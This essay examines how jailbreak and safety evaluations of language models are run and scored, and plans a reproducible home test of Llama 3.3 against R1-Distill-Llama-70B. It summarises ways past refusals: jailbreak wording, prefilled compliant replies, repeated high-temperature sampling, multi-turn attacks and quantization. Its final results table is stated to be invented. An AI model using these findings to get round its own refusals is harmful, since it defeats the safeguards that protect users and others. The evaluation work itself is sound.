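With the external filter on, jailbreak wording lowered the share of unsafe answers from 8.5 to 4.3 per cent for R1 and from 5.3 to 2.3 per cent for V3. Refusals rose to 87.3 per cent for R1 and 46.5 per cent for V3, probably because the jailbreak text contains words that trigger the filter. Without the filter, jailbreak wording lowered R1's refusal rate from 5.6 to 1.9 per cent, which contradicts DeepSeek's statement that every model gave more unsafe answers and more refusals under attack. If a jailbreak prompt fails on DeepSeek's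 website but works at home, the weights may still be the same in both places.

Of all the factors in this section, wording is the only one that home software leaves entirely to the tester.

### What the model reads besides the request

A chat program sends the model more text than the user types, most obviously a system prompt. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues at IBM Research (2025) tested how much the system prompt matters on seven open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They started with 520 harmful requests and switched three things on and off: a system prompt telling the model to be careful and harmless, an instruction about how the answer should open, and a jailbreak. A judge model rated each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful).

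Machado and colleagues started with the hypothesis that a model's attack success rate would stay the same whichever combination they sent. Even small changes to the prompt shifted the rate significantly, and could make a model more or less vulnerable. "Significantly" here means that chance is an unlikely explanation. With 520 requests, a test can detect shifts too small to matter to a user, so significance alone doesn't show that a system prompt makes a large difference. The team also looked at 40 papers on safety evaluation and found that only 10 per cent used statistical methods to analyse their attack success rates in any depth.

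Software for running models at home can set a system prompt without showing it to the user. The prompt may come from the chat program, or it may have been stored with the model by whoever packaged that copy. Testers who don't check for one can't know whether the model had already been told to be cautious or to play a character.

The program usually applies the chat template silently too. Fraser and colleagues list the template and the system prompt among the factors that earlier work had shown to change safety scores. Some templates also contain text that changes, such as the date in Llama-3.2-3B's template. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, had to hold that date constant so that every run sent the model identical text. If a program fills in the current date, a tester who repeats a request the next day sends a slightly different prompt.

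The template ends with a marker that tells the model to begin its reply. Earlier research found that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of that reply. Kaya sent 562 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model. When the model began its own replies, it almost never complied. When the test software supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, with the same requests and weights, a judge model classified 18.0 per cent of the results as harmful. Home programs normally let the model begin its own reply, so the experiment measures how fragile refusals are, not how the model behaves in an ordinary session.

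### Temperature and repeated tries

At a temperature of 0, regenerating a reply should produce the same text. Kaya regenerated 100 replies each from Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B at this setting, and every one came back identical. At higher temperatures the replies vary. Programs for running models at home have a default temperature, which users may not know about. Ollama ran R1-Distill-Llama-70B at 0.8 when Arrieta and colleagues didn't change its settings.

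Fraser and colleagues tested the effect of temperature by running SORRY-Bench at 0 and 0.7. The Llama-3.2-1B models had higher average harmfulness scores at 0.7 in every comparison, but the ranges of scores across training seeds overlapped so much that a team with only one model might have concluded the opposite. Temperature made no clear difference for the Mistral models.

Temperature matters more when somebody tries repeatedly. If a request has a chance p of an unsafe output on each try, the chance of at least one in K independent tries is

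1 − (1 − p)^K.

If a model gives an unsafe answer to a request 2 per cent of the time, the chance of getting at least one in 30 attempts is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent. A one-shot test measures the first rate, and a home tester who keeps trying measures the second. Two people using the same model, request and settings could therefore report that it "almost never" gives an unsafe answer and that it "gives one about half the time", and both could be right.

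Chouldechova and colleagues tested how temperature affects the two rates. They repeated an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who had claimed that certain settings made models much easier to jailbreak. They ran 100 harmful requests on two Llama 2 chat models (7 and 13 billion parameters) with 49 combinations of temperature and two related settings that limit which words the model can choose. They generated 49 outputs for each request and combination, about 240,000 per model.

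The one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 at all settings except the highest temperatures (up to 2.0), while the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature. Chouldechova and colleagues explain this by looking at each request separately. At low temperatures, the model answered some requests nearly every time and others almost never. At higher temperatures, many of the first group succeeded less often, and many of the second went from almost no chance of success to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but not over 49 tries. A request with a 2 per cent chance succeeds at least once in 49 tries about 63 per cent of the time, while a request whose chance has dropped from 100 to 60 per cent is still almost certain to succeed at least once.

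Two models can have the same one-shot rate of 20 per cent but very different any-of-49 rates. If one always answers the same 20 of 100 requests and never answers the other 80, its any-of-49 rate is also 20 per cent. If the other has a 20 per cent chance of answering each request on every attempt, its any-of-49 rate is practically 100 per cent. The formula therefore works for one request at a time. Using a model's average one-shot rate in it will usually overestimate the any-of-K rate, because real models refuse some requests much more reliably than others.

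Many published comparisons ignore how many tries each method gets. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their method on the larger Llama 2 model and 0.31 for an older attack. Their method generated 392 outputs per request and kept the one most likely to succeed, whereas the older attack got a single output. A request with a 1 per cent chance of succeeding per try has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two rates cannot show which method is better.

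Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repeated sampling without a jailbreak. They took 160 requests from another study and sampled Llama 2 7B 50 times per request at a temperature of 2.0. At least one output succeeded for 83 per cent of the requests. In the original study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had a reported success rate of 88 per cent on this model, and most of the others were below 60 per cent. The judges were not identical, and some of the 160 requests were harmless questions, such as how to succeed on adult dating apps, which any model might answer. Even so, a home tester could match many of the published jailbreaks by regenerating repeatedly at a high temperature.

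### Quantized copies

The short command that downloads a model for home use often determines its precision as well as its size. Kaya notes that people tend to check whether a quantized copy is still capable, but not whether it still refuses the same things.

Kaya compared 4-bit copies of three small models with the originals. On 400 jailbreak prompts that the models answered freely, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 per cent at full precision and 34.8 per cent at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy's added caution was indiscriminate, because it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. In a test where the software wrote the start of each reply, Qwen2.5-3B's harmful answers rose from 18.0 per cent at full precision to 24.2 per cent at 4 bits, according to the judge model. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test. The 8-bit copies did not differ significantly from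 the originals.

A 4-bit copy's effect on refusal depends on exactly how each number was rounded, and nobody can predict it from the number of bits. Kaya tested whether any disturbance of the weights disrupts refusal by building copies with errors of the same size as the rounding errors but in a shuffled or random pattern. Compliance in these copies moved a few points in either direction, and the average change was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the effect, and halving them roughly halved it, with Llama complying 5.8 points less often than the original.

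Results vary by conversion method. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 45 quantized copies of six models, none larger than about 7 billion parameters. Nine copies kept their text-quality scores while their refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine were made with AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that use sample text to decide how to round. The largest drop was in a GPTQ copy of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format from the home-computing program llama.cpp, changed the refusal rate by at most 2.7 points across the six models, as scored by a judge model. Kaya found no shift with this format.

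The size of the effect varies between models even for one method. Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B had a refusal rate 23 percentage points lower than the original's. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), AWQ raised the rate of unsafe answers from Llama 3.1 8B only from 16.0 to 17.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. None of these studies tested a model as large as Llama 3.3 or R1-Distill-Llama-70B, so the effect of quantizing those is an open question. Home users who run Q4_K_M copies have somewhat less reason to worry than users of AWQ or GPTQ copies, but the evidence comes from only a few small models.

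Single answers are a poor guide to how quantization affects a model's safety. Kaya's 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B had nearly the same overall rate as the original, yet only 8 per cent of its replies matched the original's exactly, and the judge's verdict differed on 9.6 per cent of the prompts. These differences went in both directions and largely cancelled out. If the original refuses a request and a quantized copy answers it, the copy may still be no less safe overall.

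### Longer conversations

Most tests with fixed prompt sets start a new conversation for each request, but in a home session, earlier messages stay in the conversation until the user starts a new one. The interface doesn't indicate that these messages can affect the model's responses.

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study by Cisco security researchers, tested 15 closed models on 2,006 single prompts each and on about 1,450 conversations in total, in which an attacker adapted its messages to the replies. The models ranked differently on the two tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed on 2.74 per cent of single prompts and 24.68 per cent of conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite failed on about 34 per cent of single prompts but only 7.89 per cent of conversations, the lowest conversation rate of any model tested.

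Cisco had already run a similar comparison on eight open-weight models, including Llama 3.3. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, report these attack success rates:

| Model | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% |
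| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |

The order changes less here than it did for the closed models. Mistral is last in both columns, and the three models that did best on single prompts stay in the better half on conversations. Gemma is the main exception, moving from fifth place to first. Cisco suggests that Google's emphasis on safety explains this, but Gemma 3 1B is by far the smallest model in the table and may be worse at following a long conversation to a harmful conclusion. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3.1 also swap places. Their single-prompt rates are close enough for chance to explain the difference, so only the conversation results suggest a ranking of the two.

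Every open-weight model did worse in conversations, but all three of Amazon's closed Nova models did better. The increase for open-weight models ranges from 1.7 to 8.5 times, slightly lower at both ends than the "2× to 10×" that Chang and colleagues give in their summary. They used Cisco's own commercial testing product and recommend such products. They also warn that a rerun may give different results because one model attacks and another judges.

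Conversations differ from single prompts in more than the number of turns, because the attacker also adapts its wording and gets more chances. If Llama 3.3 failed on any single prompt 16.7 per cent of the time, eleven independent tries would produce at least one failure about 87 per cent of the time, the same as its conversation rate. Repetition alone would probably produce a lower rate, since real requests differ in difficulty, but Cisco's figures don't show how much of the rise comes from the conversation itself. The same mix of effects may explain why a forum user found R1's distilled version more compliant after the first message.

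An average can also hide which attacks work better over several turns. In *APort Vault* (2026), a test of AI agents that make payments, attacks based on forged data succeeded once in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 times in 2,183 multi-turn ones. For the other types of attack, the number of turns made little difference. That test counted unauthorised payments, not unsafe text. By contrast, all five of Cisco's conversational techniques succeeded against Llama 3.3 between 82 and 91 per cent of the time, so that model's high rate does not come from a single technique.

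Conley and Chang also found a large difference between the versions of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning. In conversations, the failure rate was 43.47 per cent with reasoning and 88.30 per cent without it. On single prompts the difference was smaller, 23.98 against 34.15 per cent. Reasoning does not always have such a large effect. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b varied by less than one point across reasoning settings in the Beijing team's plain-prompt test, though it scored so low that there was little room for change. xAI hosts both versions of Grok, so outsiders cannot confirm that they share the same weights. With a downloaded model, a tester can switch reasoning on and off and know that nothing else has changed.

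## Who decides that an output is unsafe

Changing the judge can change the attack success rate even when the weights, prompts, settings and outputs stay the same, because each kind of judge makes different mistakes. HarmBench supplies a trained classifier, DeepSeek replaced it with GPT-4o, and ADL searched for key phrases.

### Keywords, classifiers, general models and people

The method that takes the least computing is to search each output for phrases typical of refusals and count every other output as a successful attack. Anyone can inspect the list of phrases, and the program always gives the same output the same label. But a model can decline in words that are not on the list, or apologise and then supply the dangerous material. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested models on reworded harmful requests and used both a phrase detector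 and a model judge. The detector labelled less than 1 per cent of the outputs unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. It also missed most of the refusals that deflected a request without openly declining it.

A trained classifier is a model trained on human-labelled examples for this one task. The Mistral judge that Fraser and colleagues used for SORRY-Bench learned from 2,640 labelled pairs of requests and answers, and it agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.81. It labels whether a model fulfilled a request, not whether the text could hurt anyone. In one hate speech example, it gave the same label to an essentially harmless answer from a Llama model and a highly toxic one from a Mistral model, because both fulfilled the request.

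A general model such as GPT-4o can act as a judge if the tester gives it written instructions. To apply a new policy, the tester only has to change the instructions, whereas a classifier would need retraining. However, wording unrelated to safety can affect the judge's labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant that adding an apology to the start of an answer could shift judges' preferences by up to 98 per cent.

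Human reviewers can take context into account, and experts can tell whether a set of instructions would work. But human review is slow and expensive, and reviewers disagree when they have no shared definition, as Anthropic's did in 2022. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers required hired labellers to pass a ten-example quiz and had them rate answers on a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The researchers then reviewed 90 assignments and agreed with the labellers 95 per cent of the time about whether an answer was harmful.

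A shared scale makes people's judgments consistent, but it also contains decisions that another team might reject. On this scale, an incomplete answer full of caveats counted as harmful, and wrong instructions could too if the model had gone along with the request.

### When the output is a violent story

If a home tester asks for a horror scene and the model writes a very bloody one, people can agree on what the text contains and still disagree on whether it is unsafe.

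Google's *policy guidelines* for its Gemini models rule out "sensational, shocking, or gratuitous violence, whether real or fictional", and list excessive blood and gore as an example. A careful judge applying that rule could mark the scene as a violation. Another could disagree, because "gratuitous" is open to interpretation and Google also considers artistic, educational and documentary uses, according to a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *Gemini gets new rules of behavior*.

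OpenAI's Model Spec, which defines how the company wants its models to behave, is more permissive. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presents the February 2025 version as a commitment to letting people explore and create without arbitrary restrictions. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, that version treats gore as sensitive content, which a model may produce in appropriate contexts, and puts hazardous information in a separate, restricted class. Meta's policy is also permissive on gore, while DeepSeek's is stricter.

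These policies seem to guard against different harms. Fiction can disturb readers, or be unsuitable for children, just as factual writing can. But a gory scene gives nothing useful to somebody who wants to hurt another person, so refusing to write it doesn't prevent that harm and gets in the way of novelists.

Fiction can also disguise a request for instructions. The human scale in *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives 4 out of 5, which counts as harmful, to an answer that largely complies but presents the material as hypothetical or fictional. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a similar rule at Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing. Its graders score a request presented as fiction on what it asks for. That works for a story that contains working attack code, but it does not settle the horror scene, because the user is asking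 for the gore.

The choice of policy can affect a test's result more than anything else. For example, a test might have 100 requests, 20 of them for violent stories. If the model writes all 20 stories and gives an unsafe answer to 5 of the other 80 requests, its unsafe rate is 25 per cent when the stories count as violations and 5 per cent when they don't.

### How judge errors change the rate

Even with an agreed definition, a judge mislabels some outputs. Chouldechova and colleagues describe these errors with two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe outputs that the judge flags as unsafe, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe outputs that it flags as unsafe.

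Let α be the true share of unsafe outputs. The judge correctly flags a share TPR of these, which makes TPR × α of all outputs. The safe outputs make up 1 − α of the total, and the judge wrongly flags FPR × (1 − α). Adding the two gives the rate that the tester should expect to report:

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose two models each give an unsafe output half the time, so α = 0.5. The same judge scores both, but makes different mistakes on each.

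| | TPR | FPR | Labels correct | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.46 |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.60 |

The judge's unsafe rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60 for model B and 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 for model A. The models are equally unsafe, yet B looks 14 points worse. Checking the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is 80 per cent on both models.

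In practice, judges make more errors on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a phrase-matching judge and a GPT-4 judge both often mistook one of Claude 2.1's characteristic safe responses for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models. They also suspect that error rates vary with the length of the answer.

The distilled version of Llama 3.3 writes longer answers than the original, which is a reason for caution when comparing their unsafe rates. Suppose the true unsafe rate on AIR-Bench was 45 per cent for both models and GPT-4o caught 90 per cent of the unsafe answers from each. If it also wrongly flagged about 12 per cent of Llama 3.3's safe answers and 25 per cent of the distilled model's, it would have reported almost exactly the published 47.1 and 54.0 per cent. This scenario is hypothetical, but ruling it out would require the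 judge's error rates for each model separately, and Chouldechova and colleagues say that jailbreaking studies rarely report them.

False alarms distort the results most when a model seldom fails. If 1 per cent of outputs are unsafe, and the judge catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones, the reported rate is nearly 6 per cent, and about 85 per cent of the flagged outputs are safe. Repeated tries make this worse. If a judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of safe outputs and its errors are independent, a model that never produces an unsafe output would still have at least one of 50 outputs flagged about 64 per cent of the time.

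### Working back to the true rate

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For model A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, and for model B (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5, so the apparent difference disappears. Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting it with a confidence interval when the judge is a language model.

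The tester has to estimate TPR and FPR from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that people have labelled and the judge has also scored. A small set leaves the corrected rate very uncertain. If the judge scores 1,000 outputs from model B and the calibration set holds 50 unsafe and 50 safe outputs, the uncorrected 95 per cent interval runs from about 57 to 63 per cent, which excludes the true rate of 50. The corrected interval runs from roughly 36 to 64 per cent, which includes the true rate but is too wide to distinguish most pairs of models.

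The correction fails if TPR equals FPR. The judge then flags safe and unsafe outputs equally often, so its reported rate contains no information about α, and the formula divides by zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that TPR must be greater than FPR. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the interval can widen sharply when the difference is small. If TPR exceeds FPR by only 0.05, an error of two percentage points in the reported rate becomes an error of 40 percentage points in the estimate.

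The formula can also give an impossible answer, such as −10 per cent when a judge with model A's error rates reports 10 per cent. Either chance has pushed the reported rate below the FPR, or the judge's errors on these outputs differ from those in the calibration set. The second is common enough to matter, since a judge's error rates on one model's answers may not apply to another's.

If a judge never raises false alarms and reports a rate of zero, the formula also returns zero, however many unsafe outputs the judge misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor AI agents handling transactions, concludes that nobody can put a limit on the true rate in this case without independent human labels. Zhang and colleagues reported a harm rate of zero for R1, and their judge may also have missed unsafe outputs.

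### How reliable real judges are

When DeepSeek reproduced HarmBench's results for *DeepSeek-R1*, it found that relatively small judge models such as Llama-2-13B gave unreliable labels, so it switched to a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. DeepSeek claims more than 95 per cent agreement with human reviewers, but only for its in-house test, and it doesn't give the sample size. The figure is little evidence of how well GPT-4o judged HarmBench or the jailbreak prompts.

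Even with 95 per cent agreement on the in-house test, 5 per cent of the labels are wrong. If those errors all went in one direction, R1's unfiltered unsafe rate of 25.2 per cent could be anywhere from about 20 to 30 per cent, and V3's 17.6 per cent anywhere from about 13 to 23. These ranges overlap, so in the worst case the two models could be equally safe.

Raw agreement is also higher by chance when most outputs belong to one class. If a judge and a person each label a random 2 per cent of outputs unsafe, they agree about 96 per cent of the time. Kappa corrects for chance agreement. With a safe-or-unsafe label, 95 per cent agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.87 if a quarter of the outputs are unsafe, but only 0.68 if 8.5 per cent are, the unsafe rate DeepSeek reports for R1 with its filter.

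*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) measures how much judges differ. Six general models, including Llama 3.3, judged the same answers, all written by GPT-4o-mini. Some answers responded to requests about violence, crime and similar subjects, and others to requests for advice or decisions in regulated fields, such as estimating a credit score. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa.

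The judges' agreement on whether an English answer was safe had an alpha of 0.60 for violent subjects and −0.04 for regulated ones. They still gave matching labels 74 per cent of the time on regulated subjects, because most of them called most answers safe. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of these answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. Another judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, called one answer safe in English but unsafe in Hindi translation, because it detected the missing warnings only in the Hindi.

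The better score for violence largely reflects the judges' agreement on easy cases, because GPT-4o-mini mostly refused violent requests or gave standard disclaimers. The study doesn't show that the judges would agree about a detailed answer to such a request.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested judges on much harder cases. The study attacked four open-weight models with 100 HarmBench requests, collected human labels for 6,642 outputs, and compared those labels with the verdicts of four judges, including HarmBench's own classifier and Llama Guard 3. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges did little better on average than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right only 45 per cent of the time, which fits DeepSeek's complaint about it.

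However, people labelled only outputs that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. This saved effort but left out the obvious refusals that any judge would get right, so the near-chance accuracy applies to flagged outputs and should not be used in the formula as the error rate for a whole test. The human labels do show that the flags were poor evidence of harm, since people judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 outputs harmful, or 22 per cent. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

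*Chain of Risk* (2026) reports much better results on a smaller sample. Two judge models and three people scored 80 pieces of reasoning and final answers for severity on the same twenty principles. The models agreed with the people on whether a text was unsafe with a kappa of 0.71 for reasoning and 0.74 for answers. The models' severity scores also correlated slightly better with the people's scores than the people's scores did with one another. Both studies can be right, because a model judge with a detailed rubric may do about as well as a person on a general mixture of outputs but badly on outputs that attacks produce and another judge has already flagged.

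### Scoring the reasoning or only the answer

With a reasoning model such as R1, a tester also has to decide whether the judge reads the reasoning as well as the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* reports an unfiltered HarmBench score for R1 of 58.0 when the judge reads only the answer and 35.0 when it reads both, which correspond to unsafe rates of 42 and 65 per cent. If DeepSeek scored the same outputs both ways, more than a third of those judged unsafe with the reasoning included were judged safe on the answer alone. V3, which writes no separate reasoning, scored 67.0, so R1 trails it by 9 points when only R1's answer is judged and by 32 when its reasoning is included.

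Zhou and colleagues applied the same safety instructions separately to the reasoning and the final answer. The table shows the percentage of each that GPT-4o judged unsafe.

| Test | R1-Distill-Llama-70B, answer | R1-Distill-Llama-70B, reasoning | R1, answer | R1, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 54.0 | 59.6 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 77.7 | 79.8 | 92.6 | 95.2 |
| Code interpreter | 56.8 | 65.0 | 50.4 | 61.1 |
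| Jailbreak prompts | 71.3 | 84.7 | 66.8 | 81.1 |

The reasoning was less safe than the final answers in all eight comparisons, by 2 to 14 points. Zhou and colleagues found two main patterns. Sometimes the model worked through harmful methods, recognised the problem at the end and refused in its final answer. At other times it noticed the risk early and looked for a safer way to respond, but mentioned some general information related to the request. They consider the first pattern more serious, because the user has already received the harmful content. The second may sometimes count as unsafe mainly because the judge counts any help with the request as unsafe.

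The right choice depends on who can read the reasoning. Anyone who runs R1's weights can read it, because the model writes it as ordinary text before the answer. When a home user runs the model, a refusal does little to prevent misuse if it follows a page of usable methods. A company that shows its customers only the final answer has more reason to use the higher safety score.

### Harmful prompts that break no policy

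A success rate can mislead even when the judge labels every answer correctly, if the requests were not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests they had used for repeated sampling, which came from a study by Chu and colleagues. Each was supposed to fall under one of 16 categories of violation drawn from the usage policies of large AI companies. When sent once with no jailbreak, the requests succeeded 31 per cent of the time on Llama 2 7B and 52 per cent on Vicuna 7B. In some categories, such as adult content, the rate reached 80 to 94 per cent.

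One of the adult content requests asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, and no reasonable reading of the companies' policies would forbid a model to answer it. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten political requests. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Chu and colleagues had cited success rates above 80 per cent in the political category as evidence that jailbreaks defeat OpenAI's prohibition on political activities.

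Judging whether an output is unsafe is difficult partly because the same prompt looks innocent after a harmless answer and malicious after a dangerous one. Oathout and colleagues therefore have their graders score the request before they read the response.

The same doubt affects the comparison between Llama 3.3 and its distilled version. Vishnubhotla and colleagues took their regulated-advice requests from AIR-Bench's category of operational misuse, and when they also asked the judges about the requests themselves, Llama Guard classed 64 per cent as safe and Llama 3.3 classed 81 per cent as safe. Zhou and colleagues found Llama 3.3 more than 20 points safer than the distilled model in this category, among others. They gave GPT-4o defined criteria, so its labels may be more consistent than those of judges asked simply whether an answer was safe. But some of the gap may come from the distilled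 model answering questions that many people would be happy for it to answer.

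## What a reproducible test would record and report

Zhou and colleagues found R1-Distill-Llama-70B less safe than Llama 3.3 on five of their six tests, but they did not set out to imitate home use, in which people run quantized copies, type ordinary requests and regenerate replies that disappoint them. One person with a powerful home computer can test that case in a few days, provided that they fix the whole design before the first run. A tester who chooses the judge, the prompts or the stopping point after seeing some outputs can easily and unintentionally favour the answer they expected.

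### The claim and the threat model

"Less safe" is too vague to test. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend starting with a threat model, which specifies what counts as an unsafe answer, which population of requests the result should cover, and what the person making the requests can do. The attack success rate then estimates the chance that a request from that population gets an unsafe answer under those conditions. A precise definition of "unsafe" can still produce a rate that has nothing to do with safety. Their example is a rule, which any judge could apply perfectly, that an answer is unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus".

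For the home comparison, the tester might count an output as unsafe if it encourages violence or serious crime or gives specific help with it. The rule applies to the reasoning as well as the final answer because a home user can read both. A gory story counts only if it contains such help. The tester writes each request in plain language without jailbreak wording, sends it in a new conversation, and uses no external filter. The claim is that the distilled model gives unsafe outputs more often than Llama 3.3 under these conditions. The result will not extend to jailbreak prompts, on which Zhou and colleagues found the opposite.

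### What to write down before the first run

| Field | Entry for this test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | file name, source and hash of each copy; both in the Q4_K_M format | "R1" can mean several models, and quantization can change refusals |
| Software | llama.cpp build number and graphics card | updates change the defaults |
| Chat template | each model's own, saved as text | a wrong template can cause strange outputs by itself |
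| System prompt | none for either model | standing instructions can raise or lower the unsafe rate |
| Sampling settings | temperature 0.6, all others listed, seeds 1 to 5 | the rate over repeated tries depends heavily on temperature |
| Prompt set | 200 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones | the rate applies only to requests like these |
| Outputs per prompt | five, with the first used for the main result | one-shot and any-of-5 rates answer different questions |
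| Judge | an open-weight model from another family, with its full instructions | the company behind a hosted judge may change it between runs |
| Human check | one person reads every flagged first output and 100 unflagged ones | the judge may make more mistakes on one model than on the other |
| Analysis | difference between the models on the same prompts, with a 95 per cent interval | the tester cannot pick a more flattering statistic later |

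A file hash is a short string computed from the whole file. Changing a single byte produces a different hash, so two people can compare hashes to confirm that they ran the same copy, without exchanging tens of gigabytes. The copies of the two models should come from the same packager and be quantized with the same method.

A reproducible test would record the software version, because default settings can change between versions. One example is the llama.cpp server, which runs a model and accepts requests from other programs. According to the August 2026 version of Debian's *llama-server* manual page, the default context size, which limits how much text the model can take in and write in one conversation, comes from the model file. An older Debian copy of the manual gives a default of 4,096 tokens. A long stretch of R1-style reasoning could run out of room under the old default and finish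 under the new one, so the same weights and prompts could give different results after an update.

Saving what the server did is safer than saving what the tester requested. According to the longer documentation that Debian distributes, the server returns with each output the settings it used, which can differ from those requested, and the exact text it sent to the model, including the template's markers. The defaults are a temperature of 0.8 (above DeepSeek's recommended range), sampling from only the 40 most likely tokens, a repetition penalty and a random seed. The server can also put a model's reasoning in a separate field, so the judge may not see it if a script saves only the main reply.

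Only the template field has to differ between the two models, because DeepSeek trained its distilled model with different markers from Meta's. By default, the server reads the template from the model file, where a packager could have edited it.

Llama 3.3 should not be the judge here. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that model judges favour their own outputs.

### How many prompts the test needs

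The tester first decides what size of difference would matter. Suppose Llama 3.3 gives unsafe outputs to 10 per cent of the requests, and the tester wants to detect a rise to 20 per cent in the distilled model. The usual standard is a test that reports a difference only 5 per cent of the time when there is none, and finds a real difference of the chosen size 80 per cent of the time. The second figure is the test's power. With independent samples, the number of prompts per model is

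n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. With rates of 0.10 and 0.20, the first term in the brackets is 0.99 and the second is 0.42. Their sum squared is 1.99, and dividing by 0.01 gives 199 prompts. The number depends strongly on the gap. Telling 10 per cent from 30 per cent takes about 62 prompts per model, and telling 10 from 15 takes about 686.

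Sending both models the same prompts usually reduces the number of prompts needed, though not if the two models' failures are unrelated. Only prompts on which just one model fails help show which is worse. Suppose both models fail on 7 per cent of the prompts, the distilled model alone fails on 13 per cent, and Llama 3.3 alone fails on 3 per cent. The failure rates are still 10 per cent for Llama 3.3 and 20 per cent for the distilled model, but about 124 prompts are enough.

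Extra outputs per prompt are a poor substitute for extra prompts. Outputs from the same prompt tend to resemble one another, and a standard formula gives the number of independent outputs they are worth:

effective number = n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the number of outputs for each, and ρ measures how alike those outputs are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same label). With 40 prompts, five outputs each and ρ of 0.6, the 200 outputs give about as much information as 59 independent outputs. The design therefore uses five outputs per prompt to estimate how often a user who regenerates would get an unsafe answer, rather than to enlarge the sample.

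The tester chooses 200 harmful prompts with five outputs each and 100 harmless prompts with one output each, or 1,100 outputs per model. If the computer generates ten tokens a second, and outputs average 1,000 tokens for the distilled model and 400 for Llama 3.3, generating both models' outputs takes about 43 hours.

### What the results table would look like

**The numbers in this table are invented.** They show the form of a report and are not findings about either model.

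| Measure | Llama 3.3 | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe first output, judge's labels | 22 of 200: 11% (7 to 16) | 38 of 200: 19% (14 to 25) | 8 (3 to 13) |
| Unsafe first output, after human check | 18 of 200: 9% (5 to 14) | 26 of 200: 13% (9 to 18) | 4 (−1 to 9) |
| Unsafe at least once in five, judge's labels | 41 of 200: 20.5% (15 to 27) | 58 of 200: 29% (23 to 36) | 8.5 (2 to 15) |
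| Harmless requests refused | 4 of 100: 4% (1 to 10) | 6 of 100: 6% (2 to 13) | 2 (−4 to 8) |

The brackets show 95 per cent intervals, and those in the last column come from the paired comparison. If the tester had treated the two sets of first outputs as unrelated samples, the top interval in that column would run from about 1 to 15.

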